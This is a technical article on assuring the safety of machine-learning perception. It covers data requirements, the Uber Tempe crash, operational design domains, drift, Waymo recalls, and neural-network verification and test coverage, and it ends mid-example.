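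A detector trained on this data had an average miss rate of 29.03% for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall in the image. For those between 50 and 75 pixels, who are generally further away, the rate was 46.78%. These figures are averages over a range of false-alarm settings, so they can't be compared directly with the limit of one frame in five, which the researchers had no way to test. They also left out the requirement that the car shouldn't stop unnecessarily, and without it a detector could succeed by marking everything.

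The derived requirements on distance, position and bounding boxes have numbers that an assessor can check, but those on weather, people and occlusion specify only a "sufficient" range.

### How much data, and of what kind

Developers can define "sufficient" more precisely by listing the dimensions along which images vary, such as light, weather, clothing and distance. They then divide each dimension into groups of values for which they expect the network to behave alike, a standard technique in software testing. The boundaries between groups need extra examples, because a network may handle day and night well and still fail at dusk.

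Ten conditions with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, too many to collect and label. A common compromise is to cover every pair of values, so that fog appears at least once with each distance, each type of clothing and so on. There are 45 pairs of conditions, each with 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs of values in total. Each image shows 45 of them, so at least 16 images are necessary, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

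Such a small set leaves most combinations of three values untested, because 30 images can show at most 3,600 of the 7,680. The set might contain a dark coat at dusk, dusk in the rain and a dark coat in the rain, but never a dark coat at dusk in the rain. If the network fails only when all three occur together, covering the pairs won't reveal the failure. One image per pair also gives almost no information about how often the network fails on that pair, and the count leaves out any condition that nobody listed.

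To decide how many images to collect, the National Academies recommend plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes with the amount of training data. Developers train the network on sets of increasing size and extend the curve to their target. Suppose a network misses 8% of pedestrians after training on 10,000 images and 4% after 40,000. These figures fit the formula

miss rate = 8 / √*N*

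where *N* is the number of images. If the pattern continued, a miss rate of 1% would take 640,000 images and 0.1% would take 64 million. At some point it becomes cheaper to add a radar or reduce the car's speed than to collect more images, so the target depends on the design of the whole system.

The formula may also stop working long before 64 million images. If the curve flattens, more images of the same kind won't help much, and the developers need to look for other causes of error, such as a poor sensor or wrong labels. Each driving scenario needs its own curve, because fast progress on daytime images can hide a lack of progress at dusk.

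Annotators limit the accuracy of the labels. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Web pages are probably harder to sort than pedestrians are to recognise, so the figure doesn't apply to road images, but the experiment shows why developers should have some images labelled twice and measure the disagreement. A structured labelling tool made the labels more consistent.

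Test images need to be independent of the training images. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so if developers split the frames at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training images and the score will be too high. Splitting them by journey or by town avoids this. The National Academies add that when separate teams arrive at similar data requirements, it is a sign that the requirements are valid, although teams with the same background may well overlook the same things.

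### A missing requirement in Tempe

To keep their example simple, Gauerhof and colleagues assumed that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. A similar assumption contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself at 45 mph (72 km/h) hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

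The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. At its permitted braking limit of 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 29 metres once the brakes were fully applied. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the sequence that followed:

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
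|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's path |

Two features of the design explain this pattern. The software predicted movement partly from an object's goal, and it gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the classification, so it treated the woman as a new object each time and never recognised that she was steadily crossing the road.

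The car's software could use speed to predict the path of a pedestrian who wasn't at a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, therefore oversimplified slightly when it reported that the car wasn't programmed to react to jaywalkers. The NTSB reported that the software's classifications of the woman included a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but it listed no pedestrian classification.

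A partial specification could have covered this. It could have included the invariant that a new label must not erase an object's recorded movement, which can be stated without defining a pedestrian. The software violated this invariant several times in four seconds. The invariant applies to the prediction software, not the classifier, so better training data alone would not have enforced it. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This was the company's own estimate, for an accident it had already studied.

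Shahbeigi and Hawkins present the crash as a leading example of a failure in requirements, but the NTSB found several other causes. The operator was watching a television show on her phone, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking and removed the second operator from its test cars. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it was designed to suppress braking for one second to guard against false alarms. After that second, it was designed not to brake hard if braking could only reduce the force of the collision and not prevent it.

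### Requirements that fall out of date

A requirement that was right at first can become wrong after developers retrain the network or change a sensor. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) use "requirements debt" for the incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements that build up in this way. They interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. Participants described software that no longer matched its documents, which Saeeda and Abraham call semantic drift, and updates that arrived faster than anyone could recheck them.

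One ML engineer said the main requirement for a new version was that anything that got worse should be justified by an improvement elsewhere. This may be sensible for overall performance, but it can conflict with safety requirements. Better detection of cyclists doesn't make up for a new failure to detect wheelchair users, unless someone has assessed both risks and recorded the decision.

The study usefully describes how requirements go out of date, but it can't show how common the problem is. Saeeda and Abraham say that their results don't generalise statistically. They report participants from 13 automotive companies, but their list of interviewees names only 11. Several of the types of debt they describe are each supported by only one or two quotations, and the study doesn't measure whether any type of debt led to an unsafe product.

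### Models trained on someone else's data

Developers often take a network that another organisation has trained on a large collection of images and continue training it on their own images. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually reduces the number of new images they need. However, the company that builds the network into the car (the integrator) can then write a data-set specification for only part of the data the network was trained on.

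Gauerhof and colleagues met a milder form of this problem with JAAD. They had no control over how often each feature appeared and little information about how the boxes were made, but they could see from the videos that there were no umbrellas. An integrator who receives only the weights of a pre-trained network can't inspect the training data. The original annotators may have labelled statues as people, or left out anyone sitting down. Fine-tuning may correct the resulting errors, but the integrator doesn't know what needs correcting.

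The test data may also not be independent of the training data. If the supplier collected training images from the internet, they may include the public test set that the integrator plans to use, and the score would then partly measure memorization. The integrator can avoid this problem by testing on new images recorded after the supplier finished training.

A behavioural specification still works, because it applies to the finished network however it was developed. Engineers can test the invariants and measure the misses in each driving scenario as before. The integrator can also ask the supplier for the sources of the images, the labelling rules and a version of the network that won't change without notice. Without the image sources and labelling rules, the integrator can't show that the original data were relevant, complete or correctly labelled, and has to rely more on tests of the finished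 network.

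## Documented limits, and what happens when they change

Testing a finished network provides evidence only for conditions like those of the test. An integrator therefore needs a written statement of the conditions under which the network works, and needs to know when that statement is out of date.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the car with emergency braking, it might be paved public roads, speeds from 10 to 50 km/h, daylight or street lighting, dry weather or rain, and visibility of at least 100 metres. The manufacturer claims nothing about snow or thick fog, and in those conditions the braking function should switch off and alert the driver.

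People easily confuse the ODD with the range of the training data, the conditions tested, or the conditions cars meet on the road. Examples with hypothetical pedestrians show how these four can differ.

| The pedestrian | In the ODD? | In the training data? | Covered in testing? | Met in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses a lit street in the rain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carries a mattress across a lit street | Yes | No | No | Yes |
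| Kneels beside a car to change a tyre | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wears a carnival costume | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Crosses a snowy road | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The person with the mattress is the most worrying case, because the manufacturer has promised to detect such people and has no evidence that the network can. The network may well detect people in snow, since some training images included snow, but nobody has measured how often it does. The manufacturer therefore has no grounds for adding snow to the ODD. For the costume, the manufacturer has evidence from a test, even though the training data had no such example.

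The National Academies describe roads as an open world, where a system meets new kinds of object without leaving its ODD. A narrower ODD makes such encounters rarer but can't rule them out. It can also be hard to tell whether a car is inside its ODD. Satellite positioning can show that the car is on a motorway, but if the car relies on a learned component to recognise fog, that component will sometimes be wrong. Where possible, engineers should therefore state limits in quantities the car can measure reliably.

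The Bureau of Indian Standards text lets engineers define the boundary as a space of inputs or as a profile of real-world use. An input space might include night driving, but a usage profile can also give the share of driving done at night. Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 8% at night, and one test pedestrian in ten appears at night. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%. In a northern winter, when half the pedestrians might appear in the dark, the same network would miss 4.5%. Every image would still be inside the operational design domain (ODD), but the car would miss more than two and a half times as many people. According to the National Academies, this often happens when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital moves to one with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans.

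### Safety manuals and model cards

When a supplier sells a reusable part for safety functions, IEC 61508 calls for a safety manual with it. The manual gives the integrator the information needed to use the part without undermining the safety of the whole system. ML developers often publish a model card or a data sheet instead. A model card briefly describes a model and its intended uses, and a data sheet describes how a data set was collected and labelled.

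| The integrator's question | Safety manual | Model card | A useful answer for the pedestrian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the part do? | Functional specification | Intended uses, and uses to avoid | Marks every person at least 50 pixels tall |
| How can it fail? | Failure modes, with rates for random hardware failures | General limitations | Often misses people sitting on the ground |
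| What does it assume? | Constraints on use and assumptions about the surrounding system | Usually little about a particular installation | The camera's height, lens and resolution |
| How well does it work in each condition? | No standard item for learned behaviour | Results by group or setting, if the developer measured them | Misses 1% by day and 8% at night |
| Which versions does this cover? | Exact configuration, known faults and compatibility | Model version and date | One named set of weights, with the software that runs it |
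| Where did the behaviour come from? | No standard item for training data | Training and test data, often in outline | Sources, labelling rules and known gaps |

Neither the safety manual nor the model card is enough for an ML component. The safety manual is stricter about versions and assumptions, but it was meant for designed parts, so it has no obvious place for training data or for error rates in rain. The model card has a place for both, but a developer can leave a heading nearly empty and still publish the card. Documentation can also look complete but lack a particular fact that someone needs, as Gauerhof and colleagues found when they looked for JAAD's bounding-box checks.

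A missing assumption can turn a correct test result into a dangerous one. A camera's focal length can be expressed in pixels, and a person of height *H* at distance *d* then appears

*h* = *f* × *H* / *d*

pixels tall, where *f* is the focal length. Suppose the supplier tested the network on people at least 50 pixels tall, using a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A person 1.7 metres tall reaches 50 pixels at 34 metres, comfortably beyond the 19 metres that emergency braking needs. An integrator who fits a wider lens, with a focal length of 500 pixels, halves that distance to 17 metres. The network and its test score are the same as before, but the tests no longer cover a pedestrian at the distance where braking must begin. A child 1.1 metres tall would have to be within 11 metres.

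A supplier should document the smallest pedestrian size tested, in pixels, and the camera used, so that an integrator who changes the lens can recalculate the distance limit. "Tested on pedestrians up to 34 metres away" does not give enough information to do this.

### How limits expire

Documented limits can also become wrong through data drift or concept drift, even if the document and the network stay the same. Data drift is a change in *P*(*x*), how often each input *x* occurs. Concept drift is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability that *y* is the right answer for input *x*.

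The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists sensor replacement, seasonal change and new lighting as causes of data drift. It also counts some mistakes as data drift, such as leaving important cases out of the training data. Nothing has drifted there, because the model was never valid for those cases. Retraining on better data can fix the omission, but it doesn't remove the need to check for later changes.

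Concept drift can endanger the worker in the text's example, who is near a machine while a model checks the distance between them. In an invented case, the worker walks towards the machine at 1.6 m/s, the machine's arm moves towards the worker at 1 m/s, and the arm takes 0.7 seconds to stop. The gap closes by at most about 1.8 metres in that time, so a distance of 2 metres is enough. If someone doubles the arm's speed and the stopping time stays the same, the gap can close by about 2.5 metres, so 2 metres is too little. The model receives the same distance reading as before and still classifies it as safe.

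The text defines concept drift as accompanied by a change in the distribution of inputs, but in this example the inputs stay the same. The example is more useful than the definition here. Software that only compares incoming data with the training data could detect a new sensor or a change of season, but it would find nothing unusual about the worker. Someone has to flag the change to the machine, for instance through a rule that nobody may speed it up without reviewing the model that guards it.

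The car needs a similar rule. If its manufacturer raises the upper speed limit in the ODD from 50 to 60 km/h, the required detection distance grows from 19 to about 26 metres. The network's requirement is then out of date, even though the network hasn't changed.

### Why one repair means checking everything again

Retraining on newer data is the usual remedy for drift, but it can disturb behaviour that was previously correct. In conventional safety software, engineers assign each risk one or more countermeasures and usually design these not to interfere with each other, so they can check each one separately. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this separation breaks down in ML because training data added to reduce one risk can also affect how the model handles others.

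A model with only two weights is enough to show how. Suppose it gives each object a score,

score = *w*₁ × body outline + *w*₂ × round top

and reports a pedestrian when the score is at least 0.5. The first weight is 1 and the second is −0.2, because most round-topped objects in the training data were road signs. A person under an umbrella has a body outline of 0.40 and a round top of 1, and so scores 0.20. The model misses them. The developers add umbrella pictures, and retraining moves the second weight to +0.2. The person now scores 0.60 and the model reports them.

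A round road sign on a post, with an outline of 0.35 and a round top of 1, used to score 0.15. It now scores 0.55, so the car brakes for such signs. A second weight of 0.12 would have separated the two, with scores of 0.52 and 0.47, but training would probably find such a value only if the data included signs like this. In a real network, with millions of weights, nobody can predict these side effects from the new pictures, so developers have to rerun all the tests.

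The old and new versions of a network also need to be compared case by case. Suppose the old network missed 40 of 1,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 30. The new network might detect 25 of those 40 but miss 15 people the old one detected. If most of those 15 use wheelchairs, the better total hides a new hazard. Even rerunning every test only covers the cases in the test set.

Installing the new version also brings risks. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends planning update procedures from the earliest stages of design, including how to tell when an update is safe and how to detect a failed one. A car that replaces its network while stationary can check the installation before moving off, but this check is much harder if the car is travelling at 50 km/h.

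### Agreeing on changes in advance

If every retrained version needed fresh approval, manufacturers would have a reason to postpone improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers include a predetermined change control plan in their original marketing application. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), they can then make the changes that the FDA has authorised in advance without a new application.

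The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. It issued another final version in August 2025, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The recommended contents, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises, are the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For an imaginary program that flags bleeding in brain scans, a plan could work like this:

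1. The manufacturer describes the planned changes. It will retrain the model when hospitals buy new types of scanner, and the program's purpose will stay the same.
2. It writes a protocol, which states where the new scans will come from, who will label them and what the retrained model must achieve. The model might have to find at least 95% of bleeds on the new scanner and lose no more than one percentage point on any older one. The protocol also describes how hospitals will receive the update.
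3. It assesses the impact. Retraining for the new scanner could cause more false alarms on old ones, so the manufacturer explains how the protocol would reveal this and what it would do about it.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. When a new scanner appears, the manufacturer retrains the model and runs the tests in the protocol. It releases the new version only if the model passes.

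*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance covers the FDA's three main routes to market and sets out when a change still needs a new submission. The imaginary program's plan only allows retraining for new scanners, so a version that also looked for tumours would fall outside it.

With the plan, the manufacturer files fewer applications but still has to do the testing. The plan's main safety benefit is that the manufacturer must choose the pass mark before it knows the result. Otherwise, a company that has spent months retraining a model will be tempted to accept a small loss of performance on old scanners. However, the protocol can only test for side effects that somebody thought of when writing it, and an update can cause others.

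### Waymo's school-bus recall

An update to the driverless taxis of Waymo, an Alphabet company, had a side effect of this kind. In Texas, as in other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and stay stopped while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. Waymo's software also had a feature meant to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles.

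On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo reported that after a car stopped for a school bus, the new software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's signals were still active. The feature for priority vehicles was older than the release, but the fault appeared only with the new predictions. Waymo doesn't say whether it had retrained a model. Either way, engineers who tested the prediction software on its own could have missed the fault, because the danger came from how another feature used the predictions.

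Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found the cause. A corrected version reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and the company declared a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported that the violations had continued, with 24 since the start of the school year and the latest on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. A school district police official said that about 98% of drivers who received such a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a fleet encounters far more school buses than one driver does. Waymo replied that its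 cars have one-twelfth as many crashes injuring pedestrians as human drivers, but that figure covers driving in general. Neither side gave the useful figure, which would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus.

The January violation had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the prediction software could not have prevented this. The car's safety depended on the remote worker answering correctly, which is the kind of assumption that belongs in a safety manual.

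In 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The problem therefore continued, but the correction may still have reduced how often it occurred. The fault had been on the road for only about two months before the correction, so there was more time for incidents to happen afterward. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026.

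A manufacturer can also respond to a newly discovered limit by narrowing the ODD while it works on the software. Austin's school district asked for a similar restriction when it urged Waymo to stop driving on school-day mornings and afternoons. Waymo did narrow its operating conditions after another incident, on 20 April 2026, when one of its empty cars detected floodwater on a 40 mph (64 km/h) road and slowed but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" the same day, using weather controls and revised maps to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. The permanent remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May.

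Narrowing an ODD reduces risk only while the restriction is in place, and the risk returns if the restriction is lifted before the repair covers the whole problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted motorway driving after its cars passed closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix in six incidents in April. It lifted the restriction after improving how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, and this time it began updating the driving software before lifting the restriction on 25 June.

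## Verifiability: proof, coverage and inspection

Waymo lifted its first motorway restriction after an improvement that didn't cover every construction zone. To avoid this, a manufacturer needs a check that would expose the remaining failures before they occur on the road. A requirement on a component is verifiable if such a check exists and is feasible to carry out. Showing the pedestrian network every picture its camera could take would expose every miss, but nobody could finish, so that check doesn't count. A component can be verifiable and still perform badly. For example, a short test would reveal that a network misses every second pedestrian.

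Engineers can prove that a component meets a requirement for every input in a stated range, test it and measure how much of it the tests exercise, or inspect how it works.

### Proving a bound

Proof is possible because a trained network is only arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and in many networks it then replaces a negative sum with zero. A very small network might have one input *x*, two neurons and one output *y*:

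*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, 1 − *x*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose that *x* is a sensor reading between 0.4 and 0.6, and that *y* must never exceed 0.7. Tests at a thousand readings would leave gaps between them. A proof instead works out limits for each step of the calculation:

1. 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. 1 − *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and so does *h*₂.
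3. *y* therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

These limits are correct but too loose to prove the requirement, since the true range of *y* is 0.5 to 0.6. The calculation ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same *x*. *h*₁ reaches 0.2 only when *x* is 0.6, and *h*₂ reaches 0.6 only when *x* is 0.4, so *y* can never be 0.8.

Splitting the range at *x* = 0.5 restores enough of the connection between *h*₁ and *h*₂ to prove the requirement. From 0.4 to 0.5, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is at most 0.6, so *y* is at most 0.6. From 0.5 to 0.6, *h*₁ is at most 0.2 and *h*₂ is at most 0.5, so *y* is at most 0.7. The requirement therefore holds for every reading in the range.

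The best tools keep track of formulas as well as numbers. In the upper half neither sum is negative, so *y* = (2*x* − 1) + (1 − *x*) = *x*, which can't exceed 0.6. The main difficulty is the number of splits. Each neuron can be on (positive) or off (zero), so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Tools avoid most of them by tightening the limits until a neuron can only be on or only be off. If a tool runs out of time before it finishes, it has neither proved nor disproved the property.

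### From ACAS Xu to image networks

Much of this research began with ACAS Xu, a system under development to steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and advises one of four turns or "clear of conflict".

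*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that checked ten properties of these networks. For example, a network should never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The tool proved seven of the ten properties, apart from four time-outs, but it was slow, and the 41 proofs for one property took 4.6 days of computing in total. The attempt to prove another property exposed a fault in the requirement itself. The property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.

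ACAS Xu is now a routine exercise in an annual competition for verification tools. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds for each (Ladner, Kaulen et al., *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Eleven teams submitted tools that year, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

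Most of the image questions concern robustness, meaning that the network's answer must stay the same if each pixel changes by at most a small amount. The table gives the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on some of the benchmarks.

| Task of the networks | Weights per network | Proved | Violation found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
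| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small images, using the transformer design | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tool answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, or 94%. This total overstates what current tools can do, because 1,080 of the questions concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. However, the designers of several image benchmarks removed easy questions beforehand, so the tools would do better on an ordinary test set than those results suggest.

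The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The 18 questions about the largest network start with changes to a single pixel, while the transformers are tiny but use operations that are harder to bound. The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for cars. One of the three traffic-sign networks classifies 96% of its German test signs correctly, but no tool proved robustness for any of the questions about the three networks.

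Proof is most useful to engineers in cases like the aircraft-part networks, which estimate how long a component will last from sensor readings. Because the readings have physical meanings, Collins Aerospace, which supplied the networks, could state requirements such as keeping the estimate within an expected range when the readings lie in given ranges. Seven tools answered all 62 questions, and the 17 violations are specific inputs that a developer can examine.

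### Errors in the proofs

A verification tool is software and can be wrong. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place, 58 from another and one from the winner. They can recognise a false proof only when someone produces a valid counterexample. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than any other tool. It had given wrong answers on other benchmarks, but the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed most questions with known counterexamples, so the competition couldn't show whether all 200 proofs were correct.

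Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many tools produce proofs that hold only for exact arithmetic, but a computer in a car rounds the result of each operation, and the rounding can depend on the hardware. An output proved to be just below a limit may therefore end up just above it. Engineers can deal with this by proving a slightly stricter limit, if they have a bound on the rounding error.

Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to write out each proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. An assessor would then need to trust only the checker. Such checking matters more as tools become harder to review. An AI coding assistant wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck had no recorded wrong answers, but one competition's results are weaker evidence than a proof that somebody else can check.

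### Small changes and deliberate attacks

Robustness matters for safety because an attacker can search systematically for harmful changes to an image. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the score for the correct label, adjusts every pixel's value slightly to lower that score, and repeats the process, keeping the changes within a set limit. Developers use the same method to test their own networks.

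If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. *LiST* (2026) therefore describes robustness with two figures. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a proof of robustness, is a lower limit. The gap between them can be wide. In a competition benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, the winning tool found 45 violations, while the tool that came third overall found 7.

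The competition report also gives figures for networks trained to make proofs easier. The images are 32 by 32 pixels and belong to ten classes. The permitted change is a fraction of the brightness range, which has 255 steps.

| Network and permitted change per pixel | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
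| Wide, 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard, 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide, 8 steps | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For changes of up to two steps, the wide network's true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, depending on the unanswered cases, and the standard network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. Because these ranges overlap, the proofs don't show which network is more robust. Training for the larger change also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy.

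Another approach is to design the network so that a small change in its input can't change its output much. Suppose the gap between the highest score and the next is 0.6, and the design guarantees that this gap changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance between two images. No change smaller than 0.6/2 = 0.3 units can then alter the answer. The proof takes one division, so it works for much larger networks.

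*LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with a billion weights. For comparison, it lists an earlier network with 75 million weights, which classified 41.2% of the pictures in a harder collection correctly. That earlier network's certified accuracy was 29.0% for the smallest permitted change and 12.1% for the largest. As the LipNeXt network grew further, its ordinary accuracy rose but its certified accuracy fell, which the paper attributes to the small amount of training data.

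The newer results show that robustness can be proved for some large networks, so the National Academies' 2025 statement that the methods don't scale to large, deep networks is too broad. The proofs still cover only highly restricted kinds of change, a limitation the National Academies also criticized.

### Why a proof about pixels is not a proof about pedestrians

A robustness proof covers one image and others that differ from it only slightly, for example by at most two steps out of 255 in each pixel, which is barely visible. Proving robustness for 10,000 test images covers 10,000 such small neighbourhoods, and a new image of a pedestrian will almost certainly fall outside all of them. Opening an umbrella changes thousands of pixels by far more than two steps, and so does moving the camera slightly, because pixels along the edge of a dark coat switch from dark to light.

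One benchmark covers camera movement for robots that recognise objects indoors. Several tools answered 99 of its 100 questions, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second.

Object detection is also harder to verify than classification. The competition includes a simplified detector, which must still identify the object with at least one box after a small change to the picture. The winning tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases. However, the pictures are only 52 by 52 pixels, so a pedestrian 50 pixels tall would take up almost the full height.

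A proof that a network meets a requirement is also of limited use if the requirement is faulty. A network that reports no pedestrian in a picture, or in any slight variation of it, is perfectly robust even if the picture shows a pedestrian. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by counting only correct answers, but it relies on a person having labelled each picture. To check the answer for a new picture, a verification tool would need a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, which nobody has.

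Some researchers avoid defining safety properties in terms of pixels by adding a second network that generates images. In one competition benchmark, this generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. The verification tool analyses the generator and the perception network together, so a proof can cover every image the generator can produce of a vehicle between, say, 19 and 20 metres away. This is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. The best tools answered 20 of the 21 questions, proving 8 properties and finding violations of 12. But if the generator has not learned to produce images of umbrellas, the proof does not cover them, so engineers have to show separately that the generated images represent the real world.

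A complete proof about a network may not make the system safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied an aircraft that follows the networks' advice second after second. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flies straight ahead. Their method usually took under a minute to find a near collision, with less than 500 feet (152 metres) between the aircraft. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path, and the networks' advice turned it back. Proofs about single pieces of advice can't rule this out, because the danger comes from the sequence of advice.

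The remedy is to include the aircraft's movement in the proof. Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which turns the networks into a large lookup table. They then worked backwards from every possible collision to see whether an aircraft could reach it from a safe distance. After checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, they proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (at least 1,097 km/h), which is faster than most unmanned aircraft can fly. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports similar proofs for two simplified systems. Whole-system proofs are therefore feasible when the inputs are a handful of physical quantities, but a camera image has far too many inputs for this kind of grid.

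### Coverage: how much the tests have exercised

Where proof isn't feasible, engineers test, and they need a way to tell whether the tests are thorough. For ordinary software, they measure how much of the program the tests exercise. Suppose emergency-braking software applies the brakes if a pedestrian is in the path, a collision is near and the driver isn't already braking.

- Statement coverage requires the tests to run every instruction at least once. One test in which the car brakes may be enough.
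- Branch coverage requires every decision to go both ways. This takes two tests, one in which the car brakes and one in which it doesn't.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. This takes four tests: one in which all three conditions are true, and three in which a single condition is false.

Suppose the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and" between the first two conditions. One test with every condition true and another with every condition false would still pass and achieve full branch coverage. MC/DC would expose the mistake because it includes a test with a pedestrian but no collision near, and the car would wrongly brake. MC/DC requires four tests for these three conditions, rather than all eight combinations, and the difference grows quickly with more conditions.

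These measures reveal little about a neural network. The program that runs it consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and a single picture passes through all of them. The only decision at each neuron is whether the sum is positive, and with thousands of neurons, a single picture will produce both outcomes and so exercise both branches. Since that decision has only one condition, MC/DC adds nothing to branch coverage. One photograph of an empty road can therefore achieve full coverage by all three measures, even if the network's weights are random.

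Researchers have proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test turns on, as a replacement. The two-neuron network above shows its weakness. Suppose *x* can now range from 0 to 0.7, and *y* must still not exceed 0.7. A single test at *x* = 0.6 turns on both neurons, which is full coverage, and passes with *y* = 0.6.

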